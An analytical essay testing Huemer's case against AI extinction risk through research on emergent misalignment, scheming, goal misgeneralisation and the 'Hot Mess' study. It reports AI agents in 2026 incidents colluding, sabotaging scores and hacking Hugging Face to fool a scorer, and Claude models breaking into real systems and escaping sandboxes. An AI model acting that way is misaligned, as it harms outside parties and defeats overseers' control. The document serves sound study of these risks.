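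The random changes give Huemer some support, because they behaved as his fourth premise predicts. Training on bad data is different, because it changes the weights in whatever direction makes the bad answers more probable. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns to imitate many characters from the text it first trains on, including villains. Strengthening the imitation of a villain is an efficient way to make bad advice more likely, but it also affects what the model says about crime and dictators. The researchers found a pattern of internal activity that they call a "toxic persona", and strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned too.

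An equally small change to the weights can restore good behaviour. Fine-tuning the misaligned GPT-4o on 120 examples of secure code reduced its misaligned answers to 0.1 per cent. Much of the bad behaviour is also theatrical, and strengthening the toxic persona produces something like a comic-book villain. Recommending a bank robbery does not show that a model could carry one out. More worryingly, models in the same study that learned to cheat on real programming problems became more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight, though they did not become broadly misaligned by the main test. These experiments show that a very small change to ordinary weights can produce harmful behaviour, but not that it can produce the ability to kill everyone.

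### Which networks training favours

Huemer's argument about weights depends on how likely training is to reach a lethal set of weights. The number of lethal sets and their closeness to ordinary ones do not determine that likelihood.

One proposal is that training favours kinds of network that take up more room. Scherlis and Belrose call this room a network's volume and measure it, as they did for Pythia 31M, by the chance of drawing such a network at random. According to the volume hypothesis, the probability that training ends in a particular low-loss region is roughly

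volume of that region / total volume of all low-loss regions.

Suppose that 1,000 kinds of network fit the training data and 10 of them are lethal. If all kinds had the same volume, the chance of a lethal network would be 1 per cent. With the same 10 lethal kinds, the chance would be 10,000 / 10,990, or about 91 per cent, if each had 1,000 times the volume of a harmless kind. It would be about 1 in 100,000 if each had a thousandth of a harmless kind's volume.

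Scherlis and Belrose found some support for the hypothesis by training an image classifier to do well on its training data but badly on other images. By the end of training, this "poisoned" network had a smaller volume than a normal one. They think the strictest version of the hypothesis is probably false and the others need more research. The result would help Huemer if lethal networks resembled poisoned ones, but a network that could defeat humanity would have to be very good at many things, and the poisoned network is bad at classifying new images.

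Poisoned networks also show that being close to a bad set of weights need not be dangerous. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* describes an experiment in which many poisoned networks lay near the path that ordinary training followed. They were almost perfect on the training data but got less than 53 per cent of new cases right, when guessing would have got 50. Ordinary training did not end at any of them and reached 98.5 per cent. To produce the poisoned networks, the experimenters had to reward failure, just as Betley and colleagues had to supply bad answers to produce emergent misalignment. The result is reassuring only if training rewards the right things, which a mistake could prevent.

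### The opposite counting argument

Pessimists have used the same kind of reasoning to reach the opposite conclusion. Carlsmith has discussed "schemers", AI systems that behave well in training in order to gain power later. Belrose and Pope quote his version of the argument, which goes roughly as follows:

1. A system that is not a schemer needs fairly specific goals to earn high reward.
2. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal and still earn high reward, because behaving well in training will help it to achieve that goal later.
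3. There are therefore more possible schemers than non-schemers that earn high reward.
4. Other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

Belrose and Pope offered their addition example as a reply to this argument. In that example, counting wrongly predicts that a network will memorise its training data and fail on new problems. Counting would also predict that larger networks do worse, since they can represent more of the bad solutions, but in practice larger networks usually do better. Carlsmith told Belrose and Pope that he prefers a looser version, in which the many ways of becoming a schemer are only a reason to take scheming seriously, but they think this version has the same fault.

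In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges compares such reasoning to the creationist argument that working proteins could not have evolved because so few possible proteins work. The comparison also applies to Huemer's argument.

Defenders of the pessimistic argument answered that simpler goals should count for more. This is still a kind of counting, because more of the possible strings begin with a short description than with a long one. Of all strings of 100 binary digits, 2⁹⁰ begin with a given 10-digit description, but only 2⁸⁰, about a thousandth as many, begin with a given 20-digit one. Weighting by simplicity explains why networks can solve new problems, because the rules of addition are simpler than a list of 992 answers followed by nonsense. One defender maintained that bad goals would still greatly outweigh good ones under any reasonable weighting. A critic asked why the same reasoning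 did not rule out image recognition or helpful chatbots, which work well.

The defenders' best answer is that a schemer would also do well on new problems. Developers can discover that a network has memorised its data by giving it a fresh test, but a capable schemer would pass. The success of ordinary networks is therefore weaker evidence against scheming than against memorisation, though this does not show that scheming is likely. Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less, but their criticism does not support so low an estimate. Scheming could still be probable even if one argument for it fails, and they give only brief reasons for thinking that training disfavours it.

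### Counting weights and counting goals

Huemer and the pessimists could both have counted correctly. Suppose that 100 possible goals fit the training data and 95 of them are bad. If training were equally likely to produce each goal, the chance of a bad one would be 95 per cent. Suppose also that each good goal corresponds to 1,000 times as many sets of weights as each bad one. If training were equally likely to produce each of these sets of weights, the chance of a bad goal would be 95 / 5,095, or about 1.9 per cent. We can't predict the result of training from either calculation, because training isn't equally likely to produce each goal or each set of weights.

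Huemer's own rule for such cases is to spread probability evenly over whatever explains the rest, and this might even favour the pessimists. Belrose and Pope point out that some people picture an AI as having a "goal slot", a separate part that holds its goal and directs everything else. If an AI had one, its goal would explain its behaviour, and Huemer's rule would seem to allow counting goals. Belrose and Pope doubt that training produces such a slot, because a network that specialises in its task is usually more efficient than one that can pursue any goal. They think an AI's goals are only a way of describing patterns in its behaviour.

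The experiments suggest something in between. The sign of the reward in OpenAI's code worked like a slot with two settings, although it was part of the training program, not the network. The pattern Nadaf found is inside the network, and changing it alters answers on many subjects at once. But it is more like a general character than a particular goal, and nothing in the experiments suggests that training sets it at random.

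Even people who defend counting arguments may end up giving them little weight. In a discussion of *counting arguments in ai safety*, one defender guessed that a superintelligent network with random weights would have so small a chance of being friendly that writing it down would take thousands of zeros. He then supposed that learning from human text would raise the chance to about 20 per cent, and further training to perhaps 50. He made up the numbers as an illustration, but almost all of the final estimate came from his beliefs about training.

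Scherlis and Belrose suggest measuring more directly, by estimating what share of random starting weights would lead to a particular behaviour after training. That share is almost exactly the probability that training will produce the behaviour. To apply the method to extinction, researchers would first need an example of a lethal network, or at least a reliable way to recognise one without letting it act.

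## Inputs that training did not cover

A network can fail even if its code and training data contain no mistakes, because it may receive an input unlike anything in its training. In his fourth premise, Huemer treats both such inputs and programming errors as random faults.

Suppose engineers train a delivery robot in one town and send it to another. It might drive into walls because it cannot interpret the new streets, in which case it has lost its competence and its mistakes will be as scattered as Huemer expects. Or it might drive skilfully to whatever building stands where the post office was in the old town. In that case it has kept its competence and will probably make the same mistake tomorrow.

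Going skilfully to the wrong building is an example of goal misgeneralisation. Langosco, Koch and colleagues were the first to demonstrate it experimentally, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They suggest it might be more dangerous than a loss of competence, because an incompetent system can cause only accidents, whereas a competent one can use its skills to bring about arbitrarily bad outcomes.

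### CoinRun

CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points, and nothing else scores. Langosco and colleagues trained a neural network to play from the pixels on the screen. A program generated the levels, so the network could not succeed by memorising a few routes. In a follow-up study, *CoinRun* (2023), training covered 100,000 levels and 200 million time steps. In every ordinary training level, the coin lay at the far right, next to a wall.

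The researchers then put the coin in random places. The network still dodged the monsters and jumped the obstacles, but it usually ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. It kept heading the same way, whereas its behaviour would have scattered if unfamiliar inputs acted like random faults.

To find out what the network was steering towards, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall passable. The network reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept moving right. "Move right" therefore describes its behaviour better than "go to the wall" or "get the coin". A second part of the system, the critic, had learned to estimate how many points the network would go on to earn from each position. Its estimates were highest just before the wall, and the coin did not noticeably affect them. The critic is the nearest thing in the system to a set of desires, since it rates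 some situations above others, but its ratings did not match what the network did. The system's movements were easy to predict even though it would be hard to say what it wanted.

Langosco and colleagues also propose a way to tell a misdirected system from an incompetent one by its behaviour alone. They calculate how probable its path would be if it were heading for a goal, averaged over the goals it might have. They then calculate how probable the path would be if it were a mechanism with no goal, averaged over the possible mechanisms. If the two explanations were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the system is pursuing a goal is

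p(path | goal) / [p(path | goal) + p(path | mechanism)].

In a small grid world, this value was 0.9999 for a program that went to where its goal used to be, and about 0.07 for one that got stuck. The calculation requires only wanting in the behaviourist sense.

### What makes a network learn the wrong goal

Goal misgeneralisation requires training that is varied enough to produce skills that still work in new situations, and another goal that correlates with the intended one during training but not later. Langosco and colleagues think that almost every realistic problem meets both conditions, although meeting them does not guarantee that a network will learn the wrong goal. When a network does learn a wrong goal, they expect that goal to usually be easier to learn than the intended one. A better reward would not necessarily help. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points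 out that CoinRun's reward was already correct, since the network scored if and only if it got the coin.

Developers also can't always tell in advance which wrong goal a network will learn. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained a network to find a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time, although going by shape would have worked just as well as going by colour during training.

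A third experiment is closer to the worry about AI systems that gather resources. The network controlled a mouse that scored points by opening chests, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good policy. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the mouse went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. It sometimes spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many it was carrying. The network had learned to collect keys as a means of opening chests, but it pursued them even when they brought no further benefit. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) repeated this kind of test and checked that low scores came mainly from pursuing the wrong goal rather than from incompetence.

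A surprisingly small change to the training levels can correct the CoinRun error. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in 2 per cent of the training levels, the network became much better at going to the coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), placing the coin anywhere in the rightmost fifth of each training level was enough to make a network find it anywhere in new levels. These results are good evidence that developers can prevent a particular error once they know about it. It is harder to find out which of the many things that occur together in training will later occur separately.

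### Language models that learn the wrong lesson

*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes a similar failure in language models. The researchers trained models on correctly answered multiple-choice questions in which the answer was always option A. The models learned to favour the answer's position over its content, including on data they had never trained on. The paper compares this to a 2023 experiment in which other researchers rearranged the examples in a prompt so that the answer was always A. Models then wrote plausible reasons for choosing A without mentioning the pattern, and their accuracy fell by up to 36 per cent.

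This case is less alarming than CoinRun because choosing A takes no skill, and a language model that always chose A would look broken to anyone who checked its answers. But the written reasons show that a model can stay fluent while its choices follow an irrelevant pattern. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) treats emergent misalignment as a related failure, and notes that even fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safety training.

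### Systematic and scattered failures

All of these experiments were designed to produce a consistent error, so they cannot show how common such errors are. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) studied the mistakes that models make when nothing is designed to cause them, and asked whether those mistakes look like the pursuit of a wrong goal or like a "hot mess" of actions that serve no goal.

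Their method is to give a model the same task many times, usually at least 30, and divide its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias measures how far a model's average answer is from the correct one. Variance measures how much its answers differ from their average. Hägele and colleagues call the share of a model's error that comes from variance the model's "error-incoherence". A score of 0 means the model always makes the same mistake, and a score near 1 means nearly all the error comes from inconsistency.

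For example, suppose a question has four options and the correct answer is A. Write each answer as a list of four numbers, with a 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others, and measure error by squared distance. A correct answer then has an error of 0 and a wrong one has an error of 2. Four imaginary models answer the question 100 times each:

| Answers | Error | Bias² | Variance | Share from variance |
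|---|---|---|---|---|
| B every time | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| A 70 times; B, C and D 10 times each | 0.6 | 0.12 | 0.48 | 80% |
| A 70 times; B 30 times | 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.42 | 70% |
| A 99 times; B once | 0.02 | 0.0002 | 0.0198 | 99% |

In the second row, the average answer is (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1). Its squared distance from the correct answer, (1, 0, 0, 0), is 0.3² + 3 × 0.1² = 0.12, and the other 0.48 is variance. Hägele and colleagues mostly used a formula based on the probabilities that models gave each option, but they found the same general pattern with squared distances.

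The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. This could have been because hard questions take longer, so the researchers also compared different attempts at the same question. Longer-than-average attempts were much less consistent with one another than shorter ones, although they were correct about as often.

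As the Qwen3 models grew, their mistakes on easy questions became more consistent. On the hardest questions, the share of error from variance stayed level or rose, though the trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. In larger networks, bias fell much faster than variance, which means they learned the target sooner than they learned to keep moving towards it over many steps.

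This result strongly supports Huemer's position. A plan to kill everyone would be long, and these models became less consistent as their tasks became longer. If each attempt goes wrong in a different way, a failing machine is unlikely to complete the specific series of steps such a plan requires. Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI systems may sometimes cause something like industrial accidents, but are less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently.

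### Why the result is less reassuring than it looks

In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM objects that the study measures incoherence as the fraction of a model's error that comes from variance. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would get an extremely high incoherence score but would hardly ever make a mistake. Its score would not show that it is too disorganised to carry out a plan. The larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall, even where a larger share of those errors came from variance.

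The model in the last row of the table makes only one kind of mistake, but 99 per cent of its error counts as variance because it usually gets the answer right. In general, if a model does the same wrong thing with probability q and the right thing otherwise, the share of its error from variance is 1 − q. An AI that pursued one particular harmful goal in one run out of a hundred would therefore look like a hot mess, even if it pursued that goal perfectly in that run. With a million runs a day, there would be about 10,000 such cases. The risk of extinction depends on what happens within a bad run, which a measure that compares separate runs can miss.

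It is also unclear whether long reasoning causes inconsistency. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments on reasoning length do not establish the study's conclusion. Comparing attempts at the same question removes differences in difficulty between questions, but a model may reason for longer because that attempt has already gone wrong, so the length could be a result of the problem rather than its cause.

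Scatter can also be corrected. When Hägele and colleagues averaged o4-mini's answers to each science question, the variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers, so averaging 32 answers cut it to about 1/32. They point out that an AI acting in the world usually cannot average repeated attempts, because its actions change the situation. But it can check its work and fix its mistakes, as agents now do when they spend hours on a software project. The models in the study date from 2025, and newer ones are much better at finishing long tasks.

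Hägele and colleagues suggest that scatter will probably persist because systems that steadily pursue a fixed objective are a vanishingly small share of all possible systems. They infer that nobody should expect an AI to act this way without considerable effort. This counting argument has the same weakness as Huemer's about weights. Developers are making a considerable effort to train systems that stick to an objective, so the share of all possible systems that do so is a poor guide to the ones they will build.

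Another dispute is about deception. RobertM complains that the study assumes away AI systems that behave well in tests while secretly working towards something else. Sohl-Dickstein, one of the study's researchers, replies that such a system would consistently bring about an outcome nobody wanted, so its failures would count as bias. This is true only once the system starts to misbehave, because until then there would be no error to measure.

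Hägele and colleagues state the most important limit themselves. Their tasks had clear correct answers, and they think the models' training had rewarded roughly the right thing. Where training rewards the wrong thing, they expect bias to dominate as models become more capable, because a better model will pursue the wrong thing more accurately. They conclude that preventing such mistakes in training matters more as a result. So their study supports Huemer for systems that try to do the right task and fail, but it leaves open what happens when a system succeeds at the wrong task.

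A person's life as a whole may be incoherent too. A commenter on RobertM's critique remarks that an infant's few possible actions mostly serve to get it food and sleep, while an adult's many interests fit together much less well. Yet adults are far better than infants at completing any particular project. An AI could be just as incoherent overall and still be dangerous during the projects it completes.

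### The Hugging Face break-in

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was a long failure in which AI agents kept pursuing a goal. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to break into a particular program through a particular flaw, and OpenAI intended them to work separately. But the test's designers estimate that the assigned flaw did not provide a way into 30 to 40 per cent of the programs, so many agents had impossible tasks.

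*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents then found a way to exchange messages, and sent more than 70,000 messages and files over several days. They divided up the work, and some knowingly ruined their own chances of passing to get information for the others. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening.

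The attack seems to have been unnecessary. Within hours, the agents had found a way to produce the correct answers without solving their tasks. But after reading a paper about the test, they concluded that a scoring program would check how they had obtained the answers, and most joined the attack to find out how to fool it. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had not set up any such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

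Unlike the Uber car, which drove worse because of its false picture of the road, these agents kept their skills intact, but a false picture of the scoring led them to direct those skills at a company unrelated to their assigned tasks. Training may explain why they pursued a passing score. Passing and solving the task normally go together, but an impossible task separates them, as the researchers separated the coin from the end of the level. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because the investigation did not cover how training had produced the behaviour.

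The agents often acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." One agent did refuse to take part because it judged the activity malicious, and another dropped a plan to email a researcher for access after a third agent objected. The investigators found no case of an agent trying to alert a human. Greenblatt writes in a separate summary that the agents seldom seemed motivated to deceive people, as opposed to the scoring program.

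These findings have important limits. The investigators had six days and relied heavily on AI to read more than a thousand very long records, and they warn that the AI made mistakes. About 95 per cent of the agents involved were copies of one unreleased model, which OpenAI calls highly persistent. Nobody examined whether the agents would have been willing to do anything worse.

### Claude's mistaken simulations

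Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had a similar problem on a smaller scale. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), the company describes four incidents in which its models broke into real outside systems during hacking exercises. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left them connected. In each run, one copy of a model worked alone for 10 to 34 hours.

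In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies that were checking new software. The model then used login details from one of them to enter a live database. The repository removed the software within an hour, but the model was preparing another harmful package when its session ended.

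Anthropic first judged that the incidents were closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation. It later changed its mind about how far this excused the models. When it showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from the incident one piece at a time, they judged 79 per cent of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly identified such evidence only three times. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards carrying on, and that the model was reckless about possible harm.

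Anthropic did not find a single cause, but it suggests that its training environments contributed. Many of them are simulations, so a model that assumes it is in one will usually be right during training. This assumption resembles "the coin is always on the right", except that it is about the facts of the situation rather than the goal. A model can keep its assigned goal and most of its skill while wrongly concluding that nobody real will suffer.

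Chance alone does not explain these incidents. In one of the four, Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for a fictional target with the same name, and four separate runs attacked that company. Such cases are rare, though. Anthropic searched about 481 million records and found no others of similar or greater severity. In another incident, an unreleased model stopped when it realised that its target was real. When Anthropic reran parts of that incident, the model usually carried on, so it may have stopped the first time by luck. Random variation between runs, of the kind Hägele and colleagues measured, can determine whether a competent system does harm on a given occasion.

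### How far this is from extinction

Huemer's fourth premise holds for inputs that destroy a system's competence, but it fails for inputs that leave the system competent, because its behaviour then converges on particular outcomes. None of those outcomes required anyone's death, however. The network in CoinRun ran to the right, the language models chose A, and the agents in the hacking tests sought answers and passing scores.

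Huemer could therefore adopt a weaker premise, that unfamiliar inputs seldom make a system pursue a goal that requires killing everyone. That is plausible, but it gives much less assurance against extinction than the original premise. Suppose, using made-up figures, that one unfamiliar situation in a thousand produces a competent failure, that one such failure in a million involves a goal that requires killing everyone, and that one attempt in a thousand succeeds. The chance of extinction from each unfamiliar situation would be 10⁻¹², which is very small but ten billion times the 10⁻²² in the worked example. Better training could reduce the first two probabilities, while greater capability could raise the third.

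The evidence from 2026 suggests that a large gap remains. Anthropic found no sign that its models had pursued goals beyond their assigned exercises or tried to escape oversight. When it reran the Mythos 5 incident and told the model unambiguously that the system ahead was real, the model always abandoned its original route, though it looked for a simulated alternative in 22 per cent of cases. A reminder of which systems it was allowed to touch stopped it 90 per cent of the time right after the reminder appeared, but only 40 per cent of the time three steps later. A system that stops when told the truth is unlikely to defeat humanity, even if it needs repeated reminders.

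The Hugging Face incident gives less reason to think that people can easily regain control. On 13 July, Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents, and some of them waited for the service to come back. This was a weak test of persistence because most of the agents leading the attack had stopped running the day before, for unknown reasons. Wijk and colleagues also note that, according to OpenAI, agents compromised more of OpenAI's own systems between 13 and 19 July. But breaking into computer systems did not give the agents the physical capabilities that, according to the RAND study, extinction would require.

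Both companies had given their models offensive tasks and switched off some of the usual safeguards, so the incidents are weak evidence of how often such things would happen in ordinary use. But the recklessness also appeared outside hacking. In Anthropic's simulations of other technical work, Mythos 5 tried to get out of its restricted environment in 59 per cent of runs, while the later Mythos 5.1 never did. In a simulated hacking exercise, however, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in 33 per cent of runs, compared with 82 per cent for Mythos 5. Mythos 5.1 did so only after concluding, correctly, that the situation was simulated.

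An AI's conclusion that it is being tested could be far more dangerous if it were wrong. In the false alarm of 1979, a computer test looked like a real attack. An AI with access to weapons might make the opposite mistake and fight a real war as if it were an exercise. As in other accidental wars, it would not need a new goal or a desire to kill. Some people would probably survive, however, so the war would probably not cause extinction.

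## What follows if AI systems have no desires, and if the danger does not need them

How much it matters whether AI systems have genuine desires depends on how much more dangerous they would be with desires than without them. Let q be the probability that advanced AI has genuine desires, a the probability of extinction if it does, and b the probability of extinction if it does not. Then

P(extinction) = q × a + (1 − q) × b,

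which is the same as b + q × (a − b). Evidence that changes only q therefore makes little difference unless a and b are far apart.

Huemer thinks b is far below a. Soares and Bensinger think a machine without humanlike desires could be just as lethal, so for them b is close to a. The table uses invented figures, with the same a in both cases to make them easier to compare.

| Chance that AI has desires (q) | b far below a (a = 20%, b = 0.0001%) | b close to a (a = 20%, b = 19%) |
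|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 19% |
| 1% | 0.2% | 19.01% |
| 50% | 10% | 19.5% |

If someone who agrees with Huemer that AI needs desires to cause human extinction learned that machines were as likely as not to have them, their estimate of the risk would rise from 0.2 to 10 per cent. The same discovery would add only half a percentage point to the estimate of someone who thinks AI could cause extinction without desires.

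If you give the two columns equal weight, your value for b is about 9.5 per cent, and if q is 1 per cent, your total is about 9.6 per cent. Proof that machines have no desires would lower that total by only 0.1 percentage points, whereas proof that Huemer is right about b would lower it to 0.2 per cent. Finding out whether the danger depends on desires is therefore much more useful than finding out whether machines have them.

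The value of q also depends on what counts as a desire. Someone who counts any disposition to bring something about will put q near 1, while someone who agrees with Searle will put it near 0, even if both expect the same behaviour from the machines. Evidence about behaviour is more useful because it can change a and b. If agents kept pursuing an old goal after people gave them new instructions, b should rise even for someone who was certain the agents wanted nothing.

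Yudkowsky and Soares treat consciousness as a separate topic in *Are you saying machines will become conscious?*, on their book's website. Their best guess is that today's AI systems are probably not conscious, though they are less sure of this every year, and that a superintelligence would not need to be. They compare a superintelligence to a submarine, which moves through water without swimming as a person does. They distinguish consciousness from practical self-knowledge, such as a system's ability to find and correct its own faults. Such self-knowledge would make a system more capable whether or not it felt anything. If they are right about the danger, proof that no machine will ever be conscious would not reduce it.

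### If Huemer is right

The figures above leave out people who use AI to kill on purpose. Huemer thinks such people are the biggest threat to human survival. He writes on Fake Nous that we are lucky nuclear weapons are expensive and hard to make, because if a cheap, widely available technology could kill everyone, somebody would use it.

The risk depends heavily on how many people have access. Suppose that one person in 100 million would use such a technology. If 10,000 people had it, the chance that at least one of them would use it is about 0.01 per cent. If a billion people had it, about ten of them would use it. Huemer's own example falls short of human extinction. He imagines the terrorist group ISIS killing all the Jews in the world, which would be genocide, but the killers would expect to survive it. People who want everyone dead, including themselves and their friends, are probably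 much rarer.

Misuse makes the question about desires less important, even for Huemer. If misuse added five percentage points to the risk whether or not machines had desires, his total in the middle row would be 5.2 per cent, and proof that they had none would lower it only to about 5 per cent. He concludes that people who build safety features into a superintelligent AI must also find a way to stop others from disabling those features.

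The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, raised a similar worry in an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in April 2026. He said someone who wanted AI to replace humanity could remove a system's safeguards or tell it to fend for itself. He now thinks a small group using AI to build a worldwide dictatorship is probably more likely than an accidental loss of control, partly because he sees a technical way to prevent such a loss. He wants countries to agree to develop advanced AI safely, share its benefits and not use it to dominate one another.

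Errors in military systems are the other danger that Huemer's argument does not remove, because governments have already prepared most of the steps that lead to a war. Reducing this danger depends more on what an AI controls than on what it wants. A faulty program can't launch missiles if it has no connection to them, and commanders can catch a false alarm only if they have time to check it. A war would probably leave survivors, so the risk is mainly of catastrophe rather than extinction.

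Huemer also thinks AI is more likely to save humanity than to destroy it, for example by helping to stop an asteroid or cure a pandemic. This judgement also depends on b. Suppose that other dangers have a 1 per cent chance of causing extinction and that AI would halve it. AI would then reduce the risk by half a percentage point, which is more than the 0.2 per cent risk on Huemer's side of the table but far less than the 19 per cent on the other side.

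### Systems built not to pursue goals

If steering is the source of the danger, an obvious remedy is to build AI that does not steer. Bengio launched the organisation LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to develop such a system, which he calls Scientist AI. LawZero had $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026).

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) argues that learning to predict human writing probably teaches a language model to imitate human drives, and that further training on people's ratings rewards it for its effects on people. A Scientist AI would instead estimate how likely statements are to be true. If a doctor wrote that a drug was safe, the AI's training data would record only that the doctor said so, and the AI would have to estimate separately how likely the drug was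 to be safe.

A Scientist AI would learn from a fixed set of data, so its training would not reward it for anything that happened after people used its predictions. This matters because a forecast can cause the outcome it predicts, as when a prediction about an election changes how people vote. If developers rewarded a system for such forecasts, it might learn to influence elections.

A separate program, the guardrail, releases or withholds each prediction. It uses the predictor to estimate the probability p of a specified harm with and without the release, and compares the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). For example, if releasing a prediction would raise the chance of harm from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent, the log-odds would rise by about 0.69, and a guardrail with a limit of 0.5 would withhold it.

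Training might still produce a predictor that underestimates harm whenever doing so would help to bring about some disaster. Under certain assumptions, Bengio and colleagues prove that

P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R.

All possible predictors can be sorted into groups that fit the training target about equally well. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group if engineers drew them at random before training, and C is the most that training could multiply that share. Bengio and colleagues illustrate how small R could be with a hypothetical mental-health chatbot that could seriously harm 100 users only if the predictor wrongly approved 100 of its replies to each of them. If one predictor in 100 made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

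This argument resembles the narrow-path argument but is more careful. The problem with Huemer's argument about weights is that useful networks are also extremely rare among all possible networks. Bengio and colleagues compare only predictors that are about equally good. They also state that their argument requires C to be small, meaning that training must not strongly favour the dangerous predictors. The lack of any reward for consequences makes this assumption plausible, but they do not prove it.

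The tiny number in their illustration is much less convincing, because errors often have a common cause. If one predictor in a million failed to recognise slow psychological manipulation as harmful, it could make all 10,000 errors at once, and the share would be about one in a million. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the number is only an illustration and that their theorem doesn't assume errors are independent. Their proof also doesn't cover misuse, honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, or agents that developers build around the predictor.

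Agents are a serious gap, because turning a predictor into one is easy. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, which set out the original proposal, acknowledges that someone could do it by repeatedly asking the system how to achieve a goal, carrying out its answers and telling it the results. Bengio told Wiblin that he was designing a safer agent of this kind, which would estimate how likely each action was to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal. He hopes to preserve the mathematical guarantees. But such an agent would still act to achieve goals, so people's safety would depend on whether they had chosen the right ones and whether the system estimated harm accurately.

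Restricting the machine to recommending plans would not be enough either because, as Bensinger points out, a dangerous plan is still dangerous when people carry it out. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* gives the example of someone who asks how to cure cancer and receives a plan that includes building an AI agent to do it.

A guardrail could reject such a plan, but its errors matter more when the program searches through many plans. Suppose that a program considers a million plans, half of them dangerous, and the guardrail wrongly approves one dangerous plan in 10,000. Fifty dangerous plans will get through. If dangerous plans also tend to be more effective, the program may well recommend one of the fifty, even though about 500,000 safe plans also passed. People could still refuse to carry out a plan they recognised as dangerous, but they would be less likely to recognise the danger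 in a plan too long or technical for them to understand.

*Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* also objects that a system that cannot act will be worse at science, because telling causes from correlations often takes an experiment. Companies that build agents would stay ahead. One reader replied that a system could learn a good deal about causes by assuming that they come before their effects and that people usually describe them correctly. Even if Scientist AI remained behind, it could check actions that more capable agents proposed, provided it could recognise the harm in them. Bengio plans to use it this way first.

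### Systems that imitate people

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter defend a simpler kind of AI, which learns only to behave as people do. No human has gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept its extinction if they did. A machine that took control and let everyone die would therefore be a very poor imitation of a person. Cohen and Hutter contrast these imitators with agents that plan over long periods, which developers train to be as competent as possible. They want regulators to restrict such agents without burdening safer systems.

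A critic objected that nobody has taken over the world because nobody has been able to, so we can learn little from history about what people would do with that much power. A defender of the argument replied that most people lose interest in further wealth long before they have enough to dominate everyone else, and that a good imitator of people would too. The critic's case is stronger on control, since many people have sought more power than they could get. The objection is much weaker against the claim about extinction, and the critic agreed that the vast majority of people would not want extinction.

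Imitation could still teach a machine habits that make it hard to control. *AI Safety* (2026) suggests that imitated human drives could explain why some AI systems have broken safety rules to protect other AI systems, even though doing so did not help with the tasks their users had set. An imitator might also become more powerful than any person by running many copies of itself. The main limitation of Cohen and Hutter's argument is that it does not apply to the leading AI systems, because developers also use reinforcement learning to make them better at completing tasks.

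### Whether machines with desires would be benevolent

Huemer also thinks *a* is fairly low. He thinks people who learned how to create genuine desires would probably give machines benevolent ones, and that intelligence does not make a creature want to kill less intelligent ones. He observes that people have not tried to exterminate ants, and that people with high IQs are less likely than others to want to harm anyone.

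He raises the objection that human tribes have often killed or enslaved one another, and people routinely make animals suffer for their own pleasure, so a machine modelled on us might treat us just as badly. He answers that engineers should copy the best people they know instead of the average person, and perhaps make the machine love us.

The ant example is not very reassuring. People seldom set out to kill ants, but they destroy nests when they build roads. Ants survive as a group partly because people leave them plenty of room. On Clearer Thinking, Soares argues that if AI systems do not care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, people will tend to die as a side effect. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* makes a similar comparison with invasive species, which can displace native species that live in the same way. Developers are designing AI to do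 people's work, so it may compete with us far more directly than we compete with ants.

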